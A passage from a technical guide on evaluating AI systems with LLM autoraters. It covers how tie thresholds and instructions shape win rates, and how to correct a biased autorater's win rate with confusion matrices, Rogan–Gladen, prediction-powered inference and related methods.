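Software can also round scores in a way the evaluator didn't intend. Python's built-in rounding function rounds halves to the nearest even number, so an average of 0.5 becomes 0 but 1.5 becomes 2. Rounding before applying the threshold therefore makes some half-point averages look weaker and others stronger, so it is better to apply the threshold to the unrounded average.

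The rule should also cover unreadable answers from the autorater. *LaoBench* asks the autorater once more and, if the second answer is also unreadable, records a tie to avoid favouring either system. But these ties don't reflect the quality of the outputs. Excluding these comparisons and reporting their number keeps them separate from ties the autorater actually judged, provided that one system's outputs don't cause most of the failures.

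### Fixing the rule and reporting every threshold

Freedom to choose the threshold after seeing the results makes false findings more common. Suppose two systems are equally good at every threshold, and their scores are as large, on average, as those in the example. A test at one threshold will wrongly find a winner 5% of the time. An evaluator who looks at all three thresholds will find a winner at one or more of them about 12% of the time. Fixing the threshold first prevents this, and publishing the other results shows readers how much depends on it:

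1. Before grading, choose the threshold for the main result and write down the reason. Include the rules for half-points, for orders that give opposite winners and for missing answers, and date the document.
2. If the threshold comes from human labels, use comparisons that will not be part of the final result, preferably between the same two systems. Record the agreement at every threshold and the agreement from calling everything a tie.
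3. Grade the comparisons and calculate the main win rate and its interval at the chosen threshold, whichever system it favours.
4. Publish the number of comparisons with each score, and the wins, ties, losses and half-tie win rate at every threshold.
5. If the winner changes between thresholds, say so wherever the main result appears, including in a one-sentence summary.

For the 500 comparisons, that sentence could read, "A's output was better more often (52% to 36%), but B's was more often better by a clear margin (24% to 14%)."

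## How instructions and habits change the number of ties

An autorater has its own tie threshold, which applies before any threshold the evaluator chooses. It rates one response as better only if the difference between the two is large enough, and how large varies widely between autoraters given the same scale and instructions.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, gave eight autoraters the same pairs of chatbot answers. Each pair contained two versions of an answer, which advertised the same product in different places. The autoraters answered six questions about each pair with A, B or tie, and the instructions told them to choose a tie if they were uncertain or the difference was minor. The table shows results for four of the eight autoraters on advertisements labelled as sponsored.

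| Autorater | Ties on helpfulness | Ties on overall preference | Human ties matched, all six questions | Exact agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 20.1% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.9% | 2.7% | 26.5% | 48.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.3% | 0.2% | 28.4% | 44.5% |

The helpfulness question was which version kept the rest of the answer more useful. A tie is reasonable because the rest of the answer is the same in both versions, but preferring the version with less interruption is also reasonable. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled this in opposite ways, yet their overall agreement with people is almost identical, so an agreement rate alone would not have revealed the difference.

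Signal detection theory, a framework from perception research, separates two properties that affect how often a judge calls a tie. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes sensitivity as how well the judge can tell a real signal from noise, and the criterion as how much evidence it requires before reporting a signal. An autorater may call many ties because its sensitivity is too low to detect the differences, or because it detects them but they are too small to meet its criterion.

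Instructions mainly affect the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) changed prompts to try to shift language models towards one answer. In the 14 comparisons where the criterion could shift, it shifted reliably every time, while sensitivity changed reliably in only three. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so an evaluator who rewrites the prompt has to measure it again.

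Some autoraters call ties when people see a clear winner. *GenArena* (2026), which evaluates image generators, found that its autorater did this in nearly 40% of such cases when ties were allowed. It therefore makes the autorater pick a winner, which leaves no direct way to record a real tie. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models compared search results that people had graded for relevance. The models called ties on about 24% to 45% of pairs with different grades, more often when the gap was small. They rarely chose the result with the lower grade.

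### What stricter instructions remove

Evaluators often tell an autorater to ignore formatting, length or citations so that it will not reward appearances. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built a benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, to find out what else such instructions change. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on the whole benchmark, and two smaller open models on the main part.

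The material comes mostly from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and FinQA, whose questions require calculations from financial data. In each pair, one answer is plain and the other has a citation-like display, such as source titles, reference markers or blocks of quoted evidence. There are four types of pair:

- **Equal pairs.** In 400 pairs, the researchers added the display without changing the content. Another 1,000 pairs have the same final answer and differ naturally in how they show sources. The correct verdict is a tie.
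- **Correctness conflicts.** In 150 pairs, one final answer is wrong.
- **Soft gaps.** In 100 pairs, both answers are correct and use the same main evidence, but the plain one explains its reasoning a little more specifically.
- **Moderate gaps.** In 100 HotpotQA pairs, both final answers are correct, but the one with citations omits or weakens a necessary step in its support. Another 50 pairs from FinQA omit a step in the calculation.

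Two graduate students checked 400 of the pairs without knowing the expected verdicts. Both judged 183 of 200 naturally different pairs equivalent. Both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 HotpotQA pairs with a moderate gap, but in only one of the 100 with a soft gap. Although there were only two annotators, this is strong evidence that people could see the moderate gaps but mostly could not see the soft ones.

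When told simply to choose the better answer, the autoraters often preferred the one with citation-like display in pairs they should have called ties. On the equal HotpotQA pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. A preference for longer answers doesn't explain this, because when the researchers added words without citations, all three autoraters chose the shorter version more than 92% of the time.

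The effect on a win rate can be large. Zhao and colleagues also compared complete answers to 200 questions with and without the display, presenting each pair in both orders. With ties counted as half a win, the cited version's win rate was 96.4% with GPT-5.5, 68.4% with Claude and 50.4% with DeepSeek.

Under the strictest instructions, all three autoraters called a tie every time on the equal pairs, but they chose the better answer less often on pairs with a moderate gap. The table gives the share of 200 comparisons of the moderate-gap pairs (100 pairs in both orders) in which each autorater chose the better answer, as the instructions became stricter.

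| Step | Instruction, in summary | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the better answer, or a tie if they are equally good | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 2 | Do not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| 3 | Ignore citations, length and polish unless they affect correctness or necessary information | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
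| 4 | Judge correctness first, then use complete support or specific reasoning to break a tie | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| 5 | Call a tie if both final answers are correct, even if support or reasoning differs | 2% | 11% | 15% |

Almost all the lost decisions became ties. The autoraters hardly ever chose the worse answer, so an evaluator who checked only for wrong winners would have missed these ties.

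GPT-5.5's fall to 2% is large but unsurprising, because the instructions at step 5 were to ignore the difference being tested. Zhao and colleagues treat that step as a stress test. The results at step 4 are more worrying, because Claude called ties on 28.5% of the comparisons and DeepSeek on 21%, even though the wording explicitly allows more complete support to decide the winner.

The size of the loss depends on the model and the material. At step 4, the open model Gemma 3 12B chose the better answer only 43% of the time, compared with 90% for Qwen2.5-14B. On the FinQA pairs, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time at step 4, but DeepSeek fell to 46%. Stricter wording did not always produce more ties, since Gemma rose back to 52% at step 5.

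Zhao and colleagues also reworded some of the instructions for Claude on FinQA. A paraphrase of step 4 gave 91%, close to the original. A version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced only ties. Whether better reasoning could break a tie mattered much more than the exact phrasing.

### Removing the display before the comparison

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, called TRACE, separates the removal of citations from the judgment of quality. It makes two calls to the autorater:

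1. The autorater converts both answers into records with fixed fields, including the final answer, supporting facts, reasoning, missing support and unsupported claims. It leaves out source titles, reference markers and other display.
2. The autorater compares the two records without seeing the original answers.

On the moderate HotpotQA gaps, the three commercial autoraters then chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons, and the two open models did so in 96.5% and 98.5%. On FinQA, the commercial autoraters scored 98% to 100%. TRACE also removed most of the advantage of display. When complete answers were compared, GPT-5.5 called all 400 comparisons ties, and the cited version's win rate was at most 52.3% with any of the three commercial autoraters.

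TRACE uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or roughly $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. The test also suits it unusually well. The researchers created the moderate gaps by removing support, and the record has a field for missing support, so the first call can find the flaw before the comparison begins. TRACE may recover less when one answer is better for a reason the fields don't cover, such as clearer organization. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how much each of the two calls contributes.

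The one-sentence warning at step 2 is a simpler option and is worth trying first. It kept 96.5% to 100% of the correct choices on moderate gaps. On soft gaps, it reduced how often GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer from 50.5% to zero.

### What a tie can mean

The benchmark's results lead Zhao and colleagues to distinguish three meanings of a tie:

- **The outputs are equal.** A tie is the correct verdict, and half a win for each system is fair.
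- **People are also undecided.** At least one annotator called a tie on 96% of the soft gaps, and the commercial autoraters called ties on nearly all of them under steps 3 and 4. These ties may reflect real uncertainty, though a model that calls ties too readily would produce them too.
- **The autorater missed a real difference.** People agree on a winner, but the autorater does not name one. Counting half a win for each system then hides information.

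If missed differences affect both systems equally, they pull the half-tie win rate towards 50%, as the false ties from position bias do. But they can also favour one system. Suppose people prefer A on 60 prompts, prefer B on 20 and judge the other 20 as ties, which gives A a win rate of 70%. If A usually wins because its reasoning is more complete, and B because its final answers are correct, an instruction like step 4 may turn 30% of A's wins into ties and none of B's. A would then have 42 wins, 38 ties and 20 losses, and its win rate would fall to 61%.

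A tie, like any signed score, doesn't show whether the outputs were good. Chatbot Arena separates two good outputs from two bad ones by letting voters choose either "tie" or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million of its votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose "tie" 18.7% of the time and "both are bad" 17.0%, so nearly half of the votes without a winner were for "both are bad".

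In their moot-court study, Zhang and colleagues gave neither side any credit for a vote of "both unacceptable". By contrast, *CoArena* (2026), which compares AI agents that operate computers, records such votes under a separate label but counts them as half a win for each side in its ratings. On a seven-point scale, the evaluator can get the same information by asking separately whether each output is acceptable.

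People's standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for pairs of models whose versions never changed, while ties stayed flat and votes for a winner fell. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The increase remained after they accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts, and it appeared among individual voters as well as across the whole group.

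In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner did not change. Its win rate, with ties counted as half a win, could still have fallen if "both are bad" counted as a tie. For example, if the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that name a winner, and those votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total, its win rate drops from 60.7% to 58.3%. An evaluator who adjusts an autorater's ties to match old human labels may therefore be using a standard that people no longer apply.

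### When there is no difference to find

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) use "dark current" to mean an autorater's tendency to name a winner between two identical outputs. Engineers use the term for the small current that a light sensor produces even in complete darkness.

Autoraters rarely name a winner when both outputs contain the same ordinary text. In a small test, three older open models each called a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical text. But when both outputs were blank, Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in all 80 comparisons. An autorater that does this could record a win for one system when both fail to answer a prompt, so software should catch blank outputs before grading.

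Identical outputs are also too easy a test. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of outputs that met the same requirements in different words and had the models compare each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B now named a winner every time, Qwen2.5-14B 99.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 25.8% of the time. Nobody checked whether people considered these pairs equal, so some of the preferences may reflect real differences in wording. Llama's preferences mostly do not, because in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the output in the same position in both orders.

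A stricter instruction reduced Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences from 25.8% to zero. But when one output met one more requirement than the other, the instruction also reduced the model's rate of correct choices from 94% to 50%, with ties replacing the lost choices.

A larger test used 102 pairs from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench dataset. The neutral instruction was to call a tie if the responses were "substantially equivalent in overall quality". The strict instruction was to pick a winner only if its advantage was large enough to matter in use, and to call a tie when the evidence was insufficient. Each row of the table covers 204 comparisons.

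| Autorater | Instruction | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict (one unreadable answer) | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 185 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 183 | 2 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 177 | 15 | 12 |

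The strict instruction added 66 ties for Qwen2.5-32B and only one for Qwen3.8. For Qwen2.5-32B, it removed 19 wrong choices and 48 correct ones. The other three models made fewer correct choices but no fewer wrong ones.

For Qwen2.5-32B, the strict instruction is better only if an unnecessary tie is less than about 29% as harmful as a wrong winner (19 / 66). In a half-tie win rate, an unnecessary tie changes the result by half as much as a wrong winner does, so the neutral instruction produces less total error, 35.5 points against 49.5. A team that acts on each verdict might still prefer the strict instruction if a wrong winner does real damage and a tie only means that a person has to review the comparison.

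Comparing identical outputs would not have revealed these effects of instructions and habits. Given exact copies of one response, the four autoraters named no winner in 102 comparisons under either instruction, except that gpt-oss-120b named a winner twice under the neutral instruction.

When quality has an exact definition, autoraters can avoid false winners with almost no loss in their ability to find real ones. Usami and colleagues also had three autoraters compare short programs and told them to consider only correctness, ignoring style, length and speed. All three called a tie on every one of 96 pairs of different programs that an exhaustive check had shown to be equivalent. When one program was faulty, the strict instruction lowered their rate of correct choices by at most about one percentage point. These were simple programs, and few evaluations of open-ended writing can define quality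 so precisely.

### Testing an autorater's ties

An evaluator can measure an autorater's hidden threshold before using it. The test must use the same model, instructions and output format as the planned evaluation, and it should show every pair in both orders.

1. **Compare pairs known to be equal.** Include some exact copies, but also pairs with the same content and different presentation. Count how often the autorater names a winner. Even with no false winners at all, it takes 59 independent pairs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the limit that Usami and colleagues use.
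2. **Compare pairs with a known moderate gap.** Take good outputs, remove one necessary step from each, and keep only the pairs on which at least two people independently prefer the original. Vary the presentation of the better output. In TraceJudgeBench, the better answer in a moderate pair was always the plain one, so an autorater that simply disliked citations would have had a perfect score. Record ties and wrong choices separately.
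3. **Compare the autorater's ties with human ties.** Use outputs from the systems in the planned evaluation, and calculate precision (the share of the autorater's ties that people also called) and recall (the share of human ties that the autorater matched).

Evaluators need both precision and recall, because an autorater that calls everything a tie has a recall of 100%. On the moderate HotpotQA gaps, people called ties on 9 of the 100 pairs. At step 4, Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42 pairs and DeepSeek on 33. Each matched five of the nine human ties, a recall of 56%. Precision was 11.9% for Claude and 15.2% for DeepSeek, so most of their ties missed a difference that people saw. Ties placed at random would have a precision of 9% on average.

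The results should also be broken down by type of task. In a further test of 485 pairs by Usami and colleagues, an autorater given the strict instruction chose the reference answer in 80% of comparisons overall, but in only 38% of those that tested whether a response followed precise instructions.

If the autorater misses many moderate gaps, the evaluator should loosen the instructions and repeat the test. Raising the numerical tie threshold can later turn a score of +1 into a tie, but no threshold can turn a score of 0 into a win. If the autorater ignores presentation equally well under two versions of the instructions, the version that produces fewer ties therefore gives the evaluator more choice later about which scores to count as ties.

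## Correcting a win rate for the autorater's errors

An autorater that agrees with people more often can still report a worse win rate. In the earlier table of 100 comparisons, people gave A a half-tie win rate of 55%, and the autorater matched 57% of their labels. Its own win rate was 56.5%, only 1.5 points too high. Suppose a second autorater labels the same 100 comparisons:

| Human label | Autorater: win | Autorater: tie | Autorater: loss | Total |
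|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 38 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Tie | 18 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| Loss | 8 | 3 | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 64 | 13 | 23 | 100 |

This autorater agrees with people on 66 comparisons and has a kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the other autorater. But its win rate is 64 + 6.5, or 70.5%, which is 15.5 points too high.

### When errors cancel and when they add up

Over 100 comparisons, each time the autorater confuses a tie with a win, the win rate changes by half a percentage point, and each time it names the wrong winner, the win rate changes by a full point. The next table shows the totals of these errors for the earlier autorater, labelled "balanced", and the new one, labelled "biased".

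| | Balanced autorater | Biased autorater |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in A's favour | 14.0 points | 18.5 points |
| Errors in B's favour | 12.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Sum of all errors | 26.5 points | 21.5 points |
| Error in the win rate | +1.5 points | +15.5 points |

The biased autorater makes fewer errors, but nearly all of them favor A. About half of the resulting error in the win rate comes from 18 comparisons that humans judged to be ties and the autorater scored as wins.

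Graded agreement sets a limit on how wrong the win rate can be. With H as the human score and A as the autorater's score for each comparison (1, 0.5 or 0), the error in the win rate is the mean of A − H. A mean can't be further from zero than the average size of the numbers in it, so:

size of the win-rate error ≤ mean of |A − H| = 1 − graded agreement

The biased autorater's graded agreement is 78.5%, so its win rate could be off by up to 21.5 points if every mistake favours the same system. GDPval's 66% agreement allows an error of up to 34 points. Even 95% agreement allows an error of up to 5 points, enough to turn a win rate of 48% into 53%.

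If a publication gives only exact agreement, the autorater's win rate can differ from the human win rate by at most 1 minus that figure, because no single comparison can be off by more than a full win. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that a language model matched people's preferences on 68.34% of 5,360 comparisons involving an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. Based on that agreement rate alone, the win rate could be off by almost 32 percentage points.

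### One-sided errors in practice

Two common causes of one-sided errors are a preference for longer responses and a preference for responses from the autorater's own model family. If A's responses are usually longer than B's, a preference for length helps A on most prompts.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a large one-sided error against human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini compared responses from Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 414 prompts. People chose Claude 49.6% of the time. In a labelled sample, GPT-4o-mini chose Claude on 81% of the prompts where people did, but it chose Gemini on only 50% of the others. At those rates, its verdicts would give Claude a win rate of about 65%. When the analysis was repeated on 1,000 random splits of the data, the 90% interval from the raw verdicts essentially never contained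 the human win rate. The paper did not test the cause, but own-family preference can't explain the error, because GPT-4o-mini comes from OpenAI and Claude from Anthropic.

A one-sided error can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated data for an AI tool that helps users practise job interviews. New instructions made the tool's written feedback shorter but better, with a true gain of 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. The simulated autorater favoured longer feedback, so its scores showed a difference of −0.08. Its intraclass correlation with human scores was 0.83, which most researchers would find reassuring.

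In larger simulations with biased autoraters, Arawjo found that false findings on rating scales were most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as quadratic-weighted kappa. A likely reason is that an autorater with little random error produces narrow intervals, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

An evaluator needs outside information, usually human labels, to identify an autorater's bias. If an autorater picks longer answers more often, it may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may really be better, and the verdicts would be the same in either case. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that pairwise comparisons alone cannot separate bias from quality, and that collecting 26 times as many made no difference.

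### Working back from the confusion matrix

Each row of the confusion matrix gives the distribution of the autorater's labels for one human label. Of the 40 comparisons that people called wins, the biased autorater labelled 95% wins, 2.5% ties and 2.5% losses. For those that people called ties, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and for those they called losses, 26.7%, 10% and 63.3%.

Suppose the evaluator uses this autorater on 500 new comparisons, of which people would call 25% wins, 35% ties and 40% losses. The true win rate is 42.5%. The autorater would report 55.4% wins, 15.1% ties and 29.5% losses, for a win rate of 63%, which makes the weaker system look clearly better.

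An evaluator who knows only the reported shares can recover the true ones. If w, d and l are the human shares of wins, ties and losses, then:

- Reported wins: 0.950w + 0.600d + 0.267l = 0.554
- Reported ties: 0.025w + 0.300d + 0.100l = 0.151
- Reported losses: 0.025w + 0.100d + 0.633l = 0.295

The three shares add up to 1, so replacing w with 1 − d − l in the last two equations leaves two unknowns. With less rounding, they become:

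- 0.275d + 0.075l = 0.1263
- 0.075d + 0.608l = 0.2696

The solution is d = 0.35 and l = 0.40, which leaves w = 0.25. The corrected win rate is 0.25 + 0.35/2, or 42.5%.

The correction makes the result less precise. Solving the equations is equivalent to giving each reported win 1.07 points, each reported tie −0.35 and each reported loss −0.40, instead of 1, 0.5 and 0. The distance between a win and a loss grows from 1 to 1.47, which magnifies chance variation. With 500 comparisons, the 95% interval widens from ± 3.9 points to ± 6.3, even if the error rates are known exactly. But the rates are estimated from only 100 labelled comparisons, 30 of which the human raters judged to be ties. Allowing for that uncertainty widens the interval to about ± 14, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 28% to 57%.

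This correction assumes that, for a given human verdict (win, tie or loss), the autorater is as likely to give each verdict in the new comparisons as it was in the labelled ones. It allows the shares of wins, ties and losses to change, as they do here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prefer the correction mainly for this reason in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct, so it can't correct for raters who are careless or disagree.

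Correcting three labels (win, tie and loss) requires six error rates, while correcting the full seven-point scale would require 42. Lee and colleagues simulated a scale with six grades and 200 labelled items. The correction brought the estimated number of items in one grade from 312 to 265, close to the true 250, but raised the estimate's standard error from 2.4 to 11.8. An evaluator should therefore apply the tie threshold first and correct only the shares of wins, ties and losses. If a corrected share is negative, the estimated error rates do not fit the new data.

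### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

With only two labels, the correction reduces to one formula. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected win rate = (reported win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of human-judged wins that the autorater also labels as wins, and specificity is the share of human-judged losses that it also labels as losses. If sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and the reported win rate is 60%, the corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%.

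The denominator is Youden's J, a measure of the autorater's quality that is 1 for a perfect autorater and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J also widens the margin of error. When J is 0.6, the part of the margin that comes from the new comparisons grows by two thirds. When GPT-4o-mini compared Claude Opus 4 with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, J was 0.14, which makes that part about seven times as large.

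The formula works well when the autorater is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The formula would lower a reported rate of 5% to about 2% and leave a reported rate of 20% almost unchanged. The correction did not change the study's main conclusions.

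Correcting win rates is harder for preferences between chatbots. Lee and colleagues corrected the win rates GPT-4.1-mini gave six older models on Chatbot Arena, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons. This removed almost all the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The researchers also compared the corrected estimate with a win rate calculated from the human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise, even if the autorater grades an unlimited number of comparisons. None of the seven autoraters they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for greater precision, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval.

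### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs no error rates. The evaluator has people label a random sample of the comparisons and measures how far the autorater's scores differ from theirs on average:

corrected win rate = autorater's win rate + mean of (H − A) in the labelled sample

Suppose the 100 comparisons in the first table were drawn at random from 1,000, and the biased autorater's win rate on the other 900 is 69%. The autorater's average error in the sample is +15.5 points, so the corrected win rate is 69% − 15.5%, or 53.5%. Ties need no special treatment, because they already count as half a win in H and A.

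PPI assumes that the labelled comparisons resemble the unlabelled ones, which random selection ensures. If people label only the cases that look interesting, the average error in the sample can differ considerably from the overall average. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of PPI also assume that earlier votes did not influence which models or prompts people were shown. A website that uses the results so far to choose its next pair of models breaks that assumption and needs a different method. Arawjo adds that evaluators must not use the same labels to improve the autorater's instructions, because its errors on those items would then look smaller than they are elsewhere.

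Plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone, since a noisy autorater adds its own random errors. A refinement called PPI++ gives the autorater a weight, λ:

corrected win rate = human win rate in the sample + λ × (autorater's win rate on the unlabelled comparisons − its win rate in the sample)

If λ is 0, the result depends only on the human labels, and if λ is 1, the method is plain PPI. The evaluator calculates the λ that gives the narrowest interval. The next table compares the methods on the 500 new comparisons, assuming every sample has exactly the expected mix of labels.

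| Method | Human labels | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorater, uncorrected | None | 63.0% | ± 3.9 |
| Confusion matrix | 100 from the earlier comparison | 42.5% | ± 14.4 |
| Human labels alone | 100 of the 500 | 42.5% | ± 7.8 |
| PPI | 100 of the 500 | 42.5% | ± 8.6 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.43) | 100 of the 500 | 42.5% | ± 6.6 |

The uncorrected autorater win rate has the narrowest interval, but it is the only wrong estimate. PPI++ is the most precise of the corrected estimates, though its interval is only modestly narrower than the one from human labels alone.

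Chen, Lu and colleagues found the same order on real data. They used two autoraters, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with human labels for about 45 comparisons per pair. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The researchers also proved that PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the autorater is perfect. A simple interval from 45 human labels alone would be about 25 points wide, so although the correction removed the bias, the autoraters added no visible precision in this test.

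### How many human labels an autorater replaces

The value of an autorater after correction depends on the correlation, ρ, between its scores and the human scores. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative on their own:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all comparisons))

ρ² is 0.27 for the balanced autorater and 0.40 for the biased one. With 100 human labels among 1,000 comparisons, the balanced autorater raises the effective number of labels to 133 and the biased one raises it to 156. The biased autorater is therefore better if the evaluator will correct the result, because the evaluator can measure and subtract a constant bias but not random errors. Without the correction, the balanced autorater is the better choice.

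In Arawjo's simulations, an autorater with a ρ² of 0.4 increased the effective number of labels by about half, and at 0.6 the number more than doubled. An autorater with a ρ² below 0.2 was not worth using. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system and treats 15 as the minimum. In the interview practice example, 15 labels for each version were enough for PPI to recover a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

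These minimums stabilize the correction but do not make the win rate precise. For the 500 new comparisons, 30 human labels with PPI++ would give a win-rate interval of about ±11.5 points.

### Learning what each score means to people

The methods so far correct the win rate after the evaluator has reduced the seven scores to wins, ties and losses. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, proposes using the scores directly. For each score, the evaluator calculates the average human verdict in the labelled sample, counting a tie as half a win. The evaluator then assigns each unlabelled comparison the average for its score, and the mean of these values is the estimated win rate.

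The sample of 100 scored comparisons used earlier for tie calibration gives these averages:

| Autorater's score | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human verdict | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

For the 500 comparisons whose winner depended on the tie threshold, the estimated win rate is 51%. This equals the human win rate in the sample because the two sets have the same mix of scores. The method removes the need to choose between thresholds that gave 58%, 45% and 48%, because it counts a score of +1 as 0.63 of a win instead of a full win or a tie. The estimate still depends on the human raters' threshold, which determines which comparisons they call ties.

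Some of these averages come from very few labels. Only four comparisons scored +3, so an average of 1.00 doesn't prove that people always agree with that score. Sood suggests fitting a smooth curve through the averages, which also keeps A's and B's win rates adding up to 100%. The published example tests the method's premise with GPT-5's scores in place of human ratings, so it doesn't show how well the method recovers human preferences.

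Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, share information across many models, prompts and autoraters. Their method describes each model by its strength in a few hidden skills, each prompt by how much it demands of each skill, and each rater by how much it rewards each skill. The fitting has two stages:

1. Use the plentiful autorater scores to estimate the skills of the models and the demands of the prompts.
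2. Keep those estimates fixed, and use the human labels only to estimate how much people reward each skill and where they draw the lines between grades, including ties.

The second stage has few unknowns, so it needs few labels. In tests on text and image generation, the method recovered rankings within prompt categories using as little as 10% of the human labels. It also predicted win-rate differences for models with no human labels.

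The method can fail if people value something that none of the autoraters respond to, because the skills learned in the first stage won't include it. Its intervals also don't account for any error from that stage. Predictions for an unlabelled model assume that people and autoraters will respond to its output as they did to the output of the other models.

Another approach changes the autorater itself. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to predict the share of raters who would prefer each response. If 70% of raters prefer response B, the correct prediction for B is 0.7, whereas an ordinary autorater would only name B. If the predicted shares are accurate, averaging them over all prompts gives the human win rate without counting a 51–49 split as a full win.

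The most successful version was trained on single votes. After each prediction p, the model received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. When 70% of raters choose B, a prediction of 0.7 gets the highest average reward. With the same total number of votes, training on one vote for each of 50,000 prompts worked better than training on ten votes for each of 5,000.

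For Gemma, the mean squared error of the predicted shares fell from 0.126 using the untrained model's stated confidence to 0.076 after training. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence with a single fitted number needs much less computation and reached 0.084. However, the votes in training and in this test came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing a range of characters. There is less evidence from real people. On PandaLM, the trained Gemma model chose the same response as human annotators 73.17% of the time, but this doesn't show whether its predicted shares match the real split between people.

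### When the compared systems change

Reusing old labels avoids collecting a new set for every comparison, but a change of systems can make the correction inaccurate even when the autorater and its instructions stay the same.

In the running example, only the mix of outcomes changed. The biased autorater's average error was 15.5 points on the first 100 comparisons but 20.5 points on the 500 new ones, which contain more losses for it to misjudge. PPI with the old labels would give 63% − 15.5, or 47.5%, instead of 42.5%. The table of average verdicts would also fail, because a score of +1 is more likely to be a mistake when A wins less often. The confusion matrix gives the right answer because the autorater's error rates for each outcome did not change.

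The autorater's error rates also differ between model comparisons. When GPT-4o-mini compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its sensitivity was 0.69 and its specificity 0.74. When it compared Claude with Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were 0.81 and 0.50. An evaluator who used the Flash rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the Pro comparison would change Claude's reported win rate from 65% to 92%, although people chose Claude 49.6% of the time. Each pair of rates comes from fewer than 50 labels, so part of the difference may be chance, but an evaluator with a labelled sample of that size would face the same problem.

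Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this kind of reuse with pointwise grades. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Two autoraters read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and judged whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler knew each model's true accuracy from the answer key. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen on biology questions, in percentage points.

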